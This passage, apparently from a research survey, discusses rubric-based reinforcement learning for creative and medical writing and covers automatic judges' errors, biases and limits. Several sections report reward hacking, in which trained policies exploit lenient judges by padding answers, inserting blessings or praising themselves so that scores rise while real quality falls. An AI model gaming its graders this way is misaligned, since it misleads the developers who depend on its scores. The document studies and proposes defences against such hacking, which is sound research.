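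Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the judge newly credits a bear story with meeting three criteria, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the second credit. The exploitation rate is then 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%.

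With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. The rise is better evidence of hacking than the level, because a judge's random mistakes also produce new credits. The rate in medicine also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

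The panel can be wrong too, but the physicians' criteria in HealthBench gave similar results. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it reached 31.6%. GPT-4o-mini's own scores did not reflect the decline and kept rising almost to the end of training.

The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error, which were about equally common. The writing examples in this table are invented.

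| Judging error | Share | Criterion | What the judge credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | The bear and the seal quarrel and make up | They quarrel, and the bear goes home |
| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | The story explains why the bear left the forest | The bear looks back at the trees and sighs |
| A loose match counts as an exact one | 29.4% | The last line returns to an image from the first paragraph | The last line mentions the sea |

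GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

Unstated content is especially hard to judge in fiction. A medical answer has failed to give a warning if the reader has to infer it, but an unstated reason in a story may be subtext, which Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts counted as a merit. A judge that credits only explicit statements will push the policy to explain everything, while one that also accepts inferences may credit a story that implies nothing.

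Grading by a panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. It tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and stopped shrinking at about the point in training where those scores stopped improving. Nobody has reported the same test on stories.

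### Criteria that the rubric leaves out

Even accurate judging didn't guarantee better answers. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also scored the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

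| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly list things to include. About 90% of their weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors and unwanted content. After training, answers met 42.5% of the "include this" criteria, up from 27.6%, but only 49.6% of the "avoid this" criteria, down from 51.6%. The answers also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A longer answer is more likely to contain a listed fact, but it also has more room for mistakes. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not train a model on rebalanced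 rubrics.

The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either, because its instructions required the judges to score conciseness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal, and no people compared the answers. The instructions more easily explain the drop in conciseness than the drop in factual correctness.

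### From medical answers to stories

Judging errors are probably more common with stories. GPT-4o-mini misjudged even concrete criteria, such as whether an answer lists at least three symptoms. A story criterion like "The friendship is believable" is much vaguer, and even human experts agree only moderately on such questions.

Rubrics for stories will probably also omit things that matter, though the padding will look different. A policy can't score much higher by adding facts to a story, but it can add whatever the rubric lists, such as sensory details, a flashback or a symbolic object. The five-part rubric for the bear story gives a third of its weight to things to avoid (contradictions and a spelled-out moral), a far larger share than in the medical rubrics. But it has no criterion for the quality of the sentences, so a story made entirely of clichés could get full marks. A rubric could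 add "no clichés", but nobody can list every way prose goes wrong.

It is less certain that readers would prefer the untrained model. Human annotators preferred the stories that Motwani and colleagues' model wrote after rubric training, but that method compared stories in pairs and capped their length, which leaves less room for padding. They also tested a static rubric with absolute scores, which is closer to the medical experiment. With that rubric, the stories stopped improving but did not clearly get worse.

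### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias of their own:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

One judge gives the clean score using a rubric. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. For each feature, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

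Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, with the total reward rising while the clean score stalled or fell. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on whether the exploited feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. On health questions, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 460. This is plausibly because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that did nothing to make it good.

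If the same holds for fiction, a policy will first exploit the judge's biases toward features associated with good writing. Vivid similes are probably more common in an untrained model's better stories, so a policy trained against a judge that overrates similes would soon use many more of them.

The hacked models also did worse on tasks outside the training data. On WritingBench, the original model scored 4.5. Training on the clean score alone left it at 4.4 or 4.1, depending on the prompts, and the six hacked models scored between 3.3 and 4.0. The problem did not show up on ArenaHard, another automatic test. A model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 there, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean score, even though the self-praising model's accuracy on strict instructions had dropped from 31.7% to 23.7%.

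The planted bonus was as large as the clean score that the researchers counted as the threshold for success. The experiment therefore shows how a policy finds a bias but not how strong real judges' biases are. It also shows that hacking leaves traces in the texts. A monitoring agent that read only the prompts, rubrics, rollouts and total scores compared early rollouts with late ones and identified when the hacking began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps.

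### Hiding part of the rubric

A shortcut works most reliably when the rubric rewards it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that reward less consistent by dropping a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. All rollouts for a prompt are scored with the same shortened rubric, so their rewards stay comparable.

In the earlier example, bear stories A and B both scored 0.81, because A was too long and B merely announced the friendship. If one step drops the criteria on length and the moral, A gets 1.0 and B gets 1.9 / 2.6, or 0.73. If the next step drops the criteria on the friendship and the moral, A gets 0.73 and B gets 1.0. Every criterion still counts when averaged over many steps, but a trick that satisfies only one criterion adds nothing to the score on the steps that leave it out.

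The researchers trained Qwen models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded answers to questions from outside the training set. On the medical questions, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Dropout made the decline smaller:

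| Training | Claude's highest score (%) | Average score, steps 400–600 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped mostly after the peak, and even with it the science score fell by 16 points. Stopping the full-rubric science run at its best point would have kept the score at 67.5%, well above dropout's later average. But finding that point requires a trustworthy second judge, which dropout doesn't need, and Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini.

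Randomly dropping rubric criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If a rubric includes both "sensory detail" and "vivid imagery", and each is independently dropped 50% of the time, both disappear only 25% of the time. Otherwise, at least one still rewards the same ornate prose. Yang, Guo and colleagues' Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so both disappear 50% of the time. It outperformed ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

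Neither version can help with an omission, since every shortened rubric is a selection from the same incomplete list.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, by contrast, changes the content of the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a question about the capital of France. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

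The method searches, before training begins, for responses that satisfy every criterion in the rubric but contain a serious defect. One language model tries to write such a response. If the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

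For the bear story, the attacker could write a version in stock phrases that meets all five criteria, and the repair might add a criterion about fresh language. The finished rubrics aren't much longer than the originals, with the average rising from 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one group of tests.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses with a known preference, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, safety and chat. Rubrics written in one go favored the preferred response 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad response.

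The team then trained three small Qwen models on each kind of rubric, and RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Some margins were small. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 42.4% with RubricArmor and 41.7% with the rubrics written in one go.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. Their gains remain after adjusting for length and formatting, but they did not compare the training judge with a stronger one during training. The method also depends on a model to confirm each defect. This works for factual errors such as placing Paris in Asia, but a judge that favors machine-written prose may find nothing wrong with a story full of that prose's habits.

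### The same story every time

Even a perfect judge with a complete rubric can't detect repetition across texts, because the reward for each text depends only on the prompt and that text. If the policy writes the same excellent bear story a thousand times, every copy earns the same high score. A criterion for originality doesn't help, because the thousandth copy has the same words as the first.

Training to maximize such a reward actively favors repetition. If one plot scores 0.91 and another 0.90, the average reward is highest when the policy always writes the first. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model only softens this. Under that penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds of one story over another by

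e^(difference in reward / β)

At the β of 0.01 that Mahmoud and colleagues used, a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a difference of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. Pairwise rewards don't measure variety either, because eight stories win half their comparisons on average whether they are nearly identical or completely different.

Published models repeat themselves. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent each of five simply worded story requests 1,000 times to four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. Just over half had a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character named Elias. The name was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels.

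The 11 words are too rare in the training data for frequency alone to explain this. The Allen Institute publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models, and Hamilton and Mimno found the words in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used after pre-training. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning, 8.0% of those for preference training and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories and toward a few safe alternatives.

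### Which stage of training loses the variety

Olmo's developers also publish the model at each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had each version write 16 stories per prompt and estimated how many were effectively different. The estimate fell from 6.9 for the pre-trained model to about 2.6 after full training, yet an automatic judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Comparing one story with another would show the improvement but not the loss of variety.

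Across the study's 15 tasks, most of the loss in variety of meaning came before reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pre-trained model's variety.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 |

Versions that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety on average. They kept nearly all of it on stories, but their stories were no better than the pre-trained model's. Their training used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which did not reward good fiction. The result therefore shows that RLVR causes little of the loss of variety, but not whether reinforcement learning on writing would cause more.

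The Think model's stories became more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Varied word choice is therefore weak evidence of varied plots, and so is the high entropy that Motwani and colleagues' curriculum preserved.

Two other studies found less variety after this kind of training. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) reports that the training narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in fiction. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured variety in features such as location, genre and the main character's name across stories that begin "Once upon a time". Variety dropped substantially after instruction tuning, and larger tuned models generally showed less of it than smaller ones.

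### Rewarding differences between texts

GRPO already produces several texts for each prompt, so a reward can compare them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to group texts that say essentially the same thing, then multiplies each text's quality score by the share of the other texts that differ from it.

Suppose four bear stories have quality scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the first two share a plot. Each of those two differs from two of the other three, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The other two keep rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. The mean reward is 0.675, so training makes the two best stories less likely and the other two more likely. Training on quality alone would have done the opposite.

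Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 general prompts, using a learned reward model to score quality. Training on quality alone cut the average number of distinct answers on a test of variety from 5.28 to 2.08. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow a model's output severely when the reward is a learned preference. When the reward combined quality with variety, the model gave 5.49 distinct answers. An automatic judge rated its creative writing at 905, compared with 659 for quality alone and 636 before training. The gain in quality may come from exploration, since a model that keeps trying different approaches during training has more chances to find a good one.

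In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) define variety in literary terms. Their system, DivLM, rewards a group of ten stories for spreading evenly over nine genres, three styles and three tones, and for using different names. If eight of the ten stories are somber, one is humorous and one is neutral, each somber story gets 0.33 for tone and the other two get 0.67 each. A story gets a reward for variety only if it passes basic checks, such as following the prompt and having an ending.

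The original Llama model's stories had 42% of the variety of human stories for the same prompts, measured by distance in meaning, and DivLM's had 76%. Much of the gain depended on first training the model on published fiction. Without that step, reinforcement learning raised the average variety reward by 18%, compared with 87% for the full method.

Human evaluators rated sets of five stories from 1 to 5. They gave DivLM 3.87 for variety, compared with 2.95 and 2.82 for two earlier methods, and its quality score of 4.02 matched the higher of the earlier methods' scores. They did not rate the original model or any human stories. The reward is also a kind of rubric for the whole group, so a model could satisfy it without writing better, for example by producing a comic, a somber and a neutral version of one plot.

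In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) object to rewarding the stories themselves, because reinforcing an original text makes it more likely to recur. They leave the writing model unchanged and train a second model to give it a short hint for each prompt. They reward the second model based on whether each hint leads to responses that are good, different from each other and different from what the writing model produces without a hint.

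On average, 22.8 of 64 responses to a prompt met all three conditions, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that train the writing model directly, one of them Li, Zhang and colleagues'. The hints also worked on four commercial models that weren't used in the training, giving 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct responses with slightly higher quality scores. The prompts cover many kinds of request besides fiction, and all the scoring was automatic. "Novel" here means far from what the model usually writes, which is easier to achieve than being new to a reader.

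## Where automatic judges and human readers disagree

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that automatic judges' ratings correlate strongly with people's when they rank story-writing systems, but only moderately to weakly when they rate single stories.

Averaging explains much of the difference. If a judge picks the better system's story 60% of the time, it has about a 97% chance of favoring that system in more than half of 100 pairs of stories. A leaderboard can therefore be right even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong. Averaging cancels out random mistakes, but consistent ones remain, as they do in training.

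Automatic judges can also come close to people on fairly specific questions. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, whose DivLM system rewards variety in features such as genre and tone, annotated 100 samples to check their automatic judge. It agreed with the annotators 89.9% of the time, compared with 91.6% agreement among the annotators. The judge did slightly worse than people on quality and slightly better on variety. The variety result overstates the judge's performance, because the researchers compared it with the annotators' combined verdict, which is less noisy than any one person's.

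### Machine stories with perfect scores

Broader questions about creativity are harder to judge. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from r/WritingPrompts with 100 machine-written ones, 20 from each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 readers and one automatic judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. The table shows six of these qualities.

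| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Readers gave the machine stories significantly higher scores only for authenticity and elaboration. The judge gave them significantly higher scores for all 11 qualities.

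The creativity scores are weak evidence of bias, even though the judge gave every machine story full marks. It gave human stories an average of 4.90, so its gap of 0.10 points is about the same as the readers' gap of 0.11. Novelty is better evidence, with a gap of 0.70 for the judge and 0.15 for readers. On surprise, readers on average rated the human stories slightly higher, while the judge on average rated the machine stories higher.

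The judge gave every machine story 5.00 on six of the 11 qualities. Uniform full marks are a problem for training even if the judge is unbiased, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of rollouts with equal scores.

The judge had more to distinguish among the human stories, but often ranked them differently from readers. Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which, ignoring ties, is the share of story pairs that the judge and readers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, which means they agreed on the order of about two-thirds of pairs. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where the judge did about as well as random guessing.

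Readers and the judge also seem to score creativity by different criteria. Readers' creativity scores correlated most strongly with their scores for qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration, which is visible in the text, and not at all with surprise, which depends on what a reader expected to happen.

Some of the disagreement comes from the study's design. Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, so the readers' averages are noisy, which lowers every correlation. The judge's instructions had a slot for the story but none for the writing prompt, which helps explain why its scores for usefulness, defined as relevance to the request, didn't track the readers'. 91% of the readers were native Italian speakers, and anyone who chose the Italian version read the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have hidden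 some of the differences between human and machine prose.

The exact numbers come from one open model, which Tutone and colleagues chose because others can rerun it. They note that commercial judges often agree slightly better with people. The bias probably runs in the same direction in other models, since Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models also did much worse when the best story was written by a human. Tutone and colleagues call the bias self-preference, but none of the five writers was a Llama model, so the judge was favoring stories by other companies' models, not its own.

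### Whether judges prefer predictable prose

One explanation for such a preference is that training shapes both how a model writes and how it judges writing. Post-training makes a model's stories more predictable. If it also taught the model to favor predictable stories when judging, a model acting as judge would reward habits it shares with the model that wrote the story.

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers published a version from each training stage. Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. To measure how predictable each story was, they had a language model read it and averaged the model's surprise at each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The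 score is in nats, and a lower score means a more predictable story.

The writing did become more predictable. Stories by the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising per token than those by the original, as measured by an untrained model from the other family. For Zephyr, the drop was 24% to 25%. Nearly all of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo-2's last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, increased the reduction only slightly, from 7.0% to 7.7%.

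To measure taste, the researchers asked each judge which of two stories was better, read off the probability it gave to each answer, and fitted this equation:

probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means the judge favors the more predictable of two equally long stories. OLMo-2's b was −0.057 before this training and −0.069 after it. The stories in an average pair differed in predictability by 0.40 nats, so the original preference was 0.057 × 0.40, or about 2.3 percentage points, and training added only half a point. Zephyr's b moved the other way, from +0.024 to +0.076.

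With only ten prompts, the true effect could be larger. The researchers put an upper limit of 2.7 points on the drift toward predictable writing for an average pair, and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Each pair also compared stories from two different training stages, so the researchers can't separate a preference for unpredictable prose from a preference for the work of better-trained models.

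The finding weakens the idea that training changes a judge's taste along with its writing. OLMo-2 already slightly favored predictable stories before the later training began. The experiment doesn't test whether judges favor stories from their own model family, because no judge was given any. A judge ten times larger may also behave differently. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the Llama judge gave more predictable text higher scores on all 11 qualities, and this tendency was strongest for originality and novelty.

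Preferring predictable text can also be good judgment. Tutone and colleagues' readers weakly preferred it too. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but matched in quality, and failed. Asking the Zephyr model for an improbable story did not measurably change predictability. Making its word choices more random did, but some of the stories became incoherent. In one, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, but a paragraph later the river has been erased from the map. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable one better in six.

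Training also made the judges worse at judging creativity, even in a basic check. The researchers paired stories with copies whose words were in random order and asked which text was more creative. The untrained OLMo-2 and Zephyr models picked the real story 95% and 88% of the time, but every trained version failed. The trained OLMo-2 versions picked it 47% or 48% of the time, mostly because they chose whichever text came first, and Zephyr's fine-tuned version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. When asked which text was better, every version picked the real story at least 88% of the time.

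Nik Khah and Bahreini think the fine-tuned Zephyr judge equates "creative" with "unusual". If so, using a small judge to score creativity could reward nonsense, which a developer can check first by scoring a few scrambled stories. The judges also had trouble choosing the better of two stories when one answered a different prompt, picking the right one only 50% to 70% of the time.

### Longer texts and the order of reading

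Most tests of automatic judges use texts of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, a benchmark of longer texts, including research reports, scientific surveys and creative writing. The creative writing part has 526 pairs, in English and Chinese, from WritingPreferenceBench, which tests judges' taste in choosing between two competent texts.

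Seven models, one of them tested both with and without a reasoning step, averaged 57.7% on these pairs. Giving them a rubric barely changed the average, which was then 57.8%. On one set of research reports, rubrics raised the average from about 55% to 71%. Rubrics may help there because reports have more explicit standards to meet.

Length didn't explain the low accuracy on creative writing. Chen and colleagues sorted the pairs into four groups by length, and four strong judges did no worse on the longest group than on the shortest, with some doing better. But on scientific surveys, accuracy generally fell as the texts got longer.

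The order of the two texts mattered far more. Chen and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and counted how often its preference flipped. A flipped verdict is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counts as 50% accuracy. The last column shows the approximate accuracy with those pairs excluded.

| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Preference flipped (%) | Accuracy without flips (%) |
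|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 63.9 | 21.3 | 68 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 61.6 | 16.0 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 17.9 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8 | 43.0 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 62.0 | 72 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9 | 10.6 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 78.7 | 55 |

Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge but still disagreed with the annotators on more than 40% of pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on most pairs but agreed with the annotators on 72% of the rest. Training only on its stable verdicts would discard 62% of the comparisons but raise the signal (2p − 1, where p is the rate of agreement with the annotators) from 0.17 to 0.44. The same filter would help little with GPT-5.2, because even its stable verdicts were barely better than guessing.

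Long texts can also mislead an automatic judge by covering many topics. One research request was about how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, almost all of it general background, with a few sentences on the actual difficulty. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

These results are weak evidence about novels. The benchmark's creative texts average 3,509 tokens, and that figure probably covers both texts in a pair, because the benchmark counts 526 outputs for 526 pairs. An 80,000-word novel has more than 100,000 tokens. To judge one, a model has to notice contradictions between distant chapters, such as a character who can't swim in chapter one but swims in chapter thirty. Early-2025 models mostly failed to find such errors even in Ahuja and colleagues' stories of at most 4,000 words.

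### When readers disagree with each other

An automatic judge that doesn't know who is reading can't agree with every reader if readers want different things. Suppose 70% of readers prefer a story that ends with a joke and 30% prefer one that ends quietly. The judge does best by always picking the joke, which agrees with 70% of readers.

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, looked for this limit in 10,794 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They kept requests that were creative or drawn from everyday life and didn't depend on technical accuracy. Creative writing was the largest topic, at 18%. Users named a winner in 79% of the comparisons, but when two annotators reviewed 50 of the pairs, they found both responses acceptable more than 92% of the time.

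Seven reward models agreed with the users 60% to 69% of the time, averaged over two test sets. The same models scored 59% to 84% on a general benchmark that rewards correctness, so models that were much better at recognizing correct answers were only slightly better on matters of taste. Jia and colleagues conclude that accuracy on subjective requests levels off near 70%, and they point to earlier studies in which people agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time.

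Agreement between people isn't quite the same as a judge's ceiling, though. If a share m of readers prefers one text, the best possible judge is right with probability m, while two readers picked at random agree with probability

m² + (1 − m)²

In the bear example, the judge's ceiling is 70%, but two readers agree only 58% of the time. If two readers agree 70% of the time, the ceiling can be anywhere from 70% to 82%, and if they agree 80% of the time, it can be from 80% to 89%. The ceiling is highest when readers split in the same proportion on every pair, and lowest when they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

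If those agreement figures apply to creative requests, the reward models still have room to improve. They may not apply, because they come from other datasets, and people may agree less about stories than about the responses in those studies.

Disagreement can also be much greater on some comparisons than on others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers used a Korean writing rubric to score 30 essays, six by students and six by each of four language models. All three gave every model a higher average than the students, by between 9 and 31 points. But two ranked Qwen2 first among the models, and the third ranked GPT-4o first. An automatic judge could easily learn to predict how these readers would compare students with models, but no single ranking of the models would match all three readers. The rankings are rough because each source supplied only six essays.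 Still, the study shows that people, too, sometimes score machine prose higher than human prose, at least when they mark by rubric.

When readers disagree, training exaggerates the majority's preference. If 70% of readers prefer a story that ends with a joke and 30% prefer a quiet ending, a reward that follows the majority favors the joke every time, and the policy learns to end more and more stories with one. If training continues far enough, the 30% get no endings they like.

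### Telling the judge what a reader wants

Jia and colleagues address this disagreement by giving the judge a reader's criteria along with the two texts. They had GPT-4o read each pair of responses and guess why someone might prefer the first and why someone might prefer the second. This turned each comparison into two training examples with opposite answers. For a pair of bear stories, the criterion might be humor in one example and a calm ending in the other.

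Qwen models trained on these examples learned to follow the criteria closely. On topics left out of training, a 4-billion-parameter version chose the intended response 97.0% of the time when the criteria matched the user's actual choice and 97.5% when they supported the opposite one. GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% and 89.3%, so it was worse at applying a taste that went against most of its evidence or its own leaning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without criteria matched users' choices only 64.6% of the time.

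The 97% score shows that a judge can recognize which text fits a description. It doesn't show that accuracy in predicting taste rose from 65%, because GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing both responses. If only one bear story is funny, "prefers humor" almost reveals the answer. Readers would have to describe their preferences before seeing the stories, and many people only find out what they like by reading.

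In some tests, the researchers made the criteria less helpful by deleting some, adding irrelevant ones, or replacing a few with criteria that favored the other response. With the replacements, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 72.1%, while the trained model's stayed at 93.5%. Its training had included similar noise, and the tests kept most of the original criteria.

The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 95.6% over the tests on new topics when it was trained to read both texts together, but 71.1% when it was trained to score each one separately. Many preferences are relative. A reader who wants a detailed story has no fixed amount of detail in mind, but can say which of two stories has more.

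Changing the stated criteria can also reverse a leaderboard. Jia and colleagues ranked 12 models by their responses to 522 everyday requests. DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last for a reader who wants depth and detailed analysis, and the two swapped places for a reader who wants short, easy responses. The researchers suggest using such judges to train models as well, but they only tested ranking.

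### Experts choosing between research proposals

Research proposals, like essays, have no answer key, but experts still hold strong opinions about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) builds a test from AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

The discussions helped because some disagreements were misreadings, though others were real differences over whether a technique would work. Researchers' estimated agreement was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% after discussion, counting only scores that a researcher was strongly confident in. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs and raised the estimate to 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was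 83%.

Baig and colleagues report that the models matched the experts on about 41% to 60% of the 92 pairs, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Random guessing would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and testing several models makes it more likely that one of them would do so by luck. The evidence that any of them had the experts' taste is therefore weak. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

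Disagreement among the experts can't explain the 17-point gap, because the human estimate of 77% already reflects that disagreement. Part of the cause may be how the models judge proposals. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it, which would lead them to overrate an unpromising proposal that fits the question well.

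A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent around ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 had used few tokens and had no web search. More tokens and web search could make the models more accurate, but more time could also change the experts' labels.

Models do much better when an experiment's outcome supplies the score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 could correct its course after each experiment, whereas a model taking TASTE has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it.

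## Blind comparisons between AI and human writers

In most human evaluations so far, readers compared a trained model with an earlier version of itself. Motwani and colleagues' annotators, for instance, were given no human-written stories. To measure the gap between models and good human writers, readers need to compare texts by both without knowing who wrote which.

### Imitating fifty authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, had 28 writers compete with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney. All but one of the writers had or were pursuing a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main American graduate degree in creative writing.

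For each task, a writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, then had to write that passage in the author's voice in 200 to 450 words. Writers earned $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each human excerpt was paired with one by a model.

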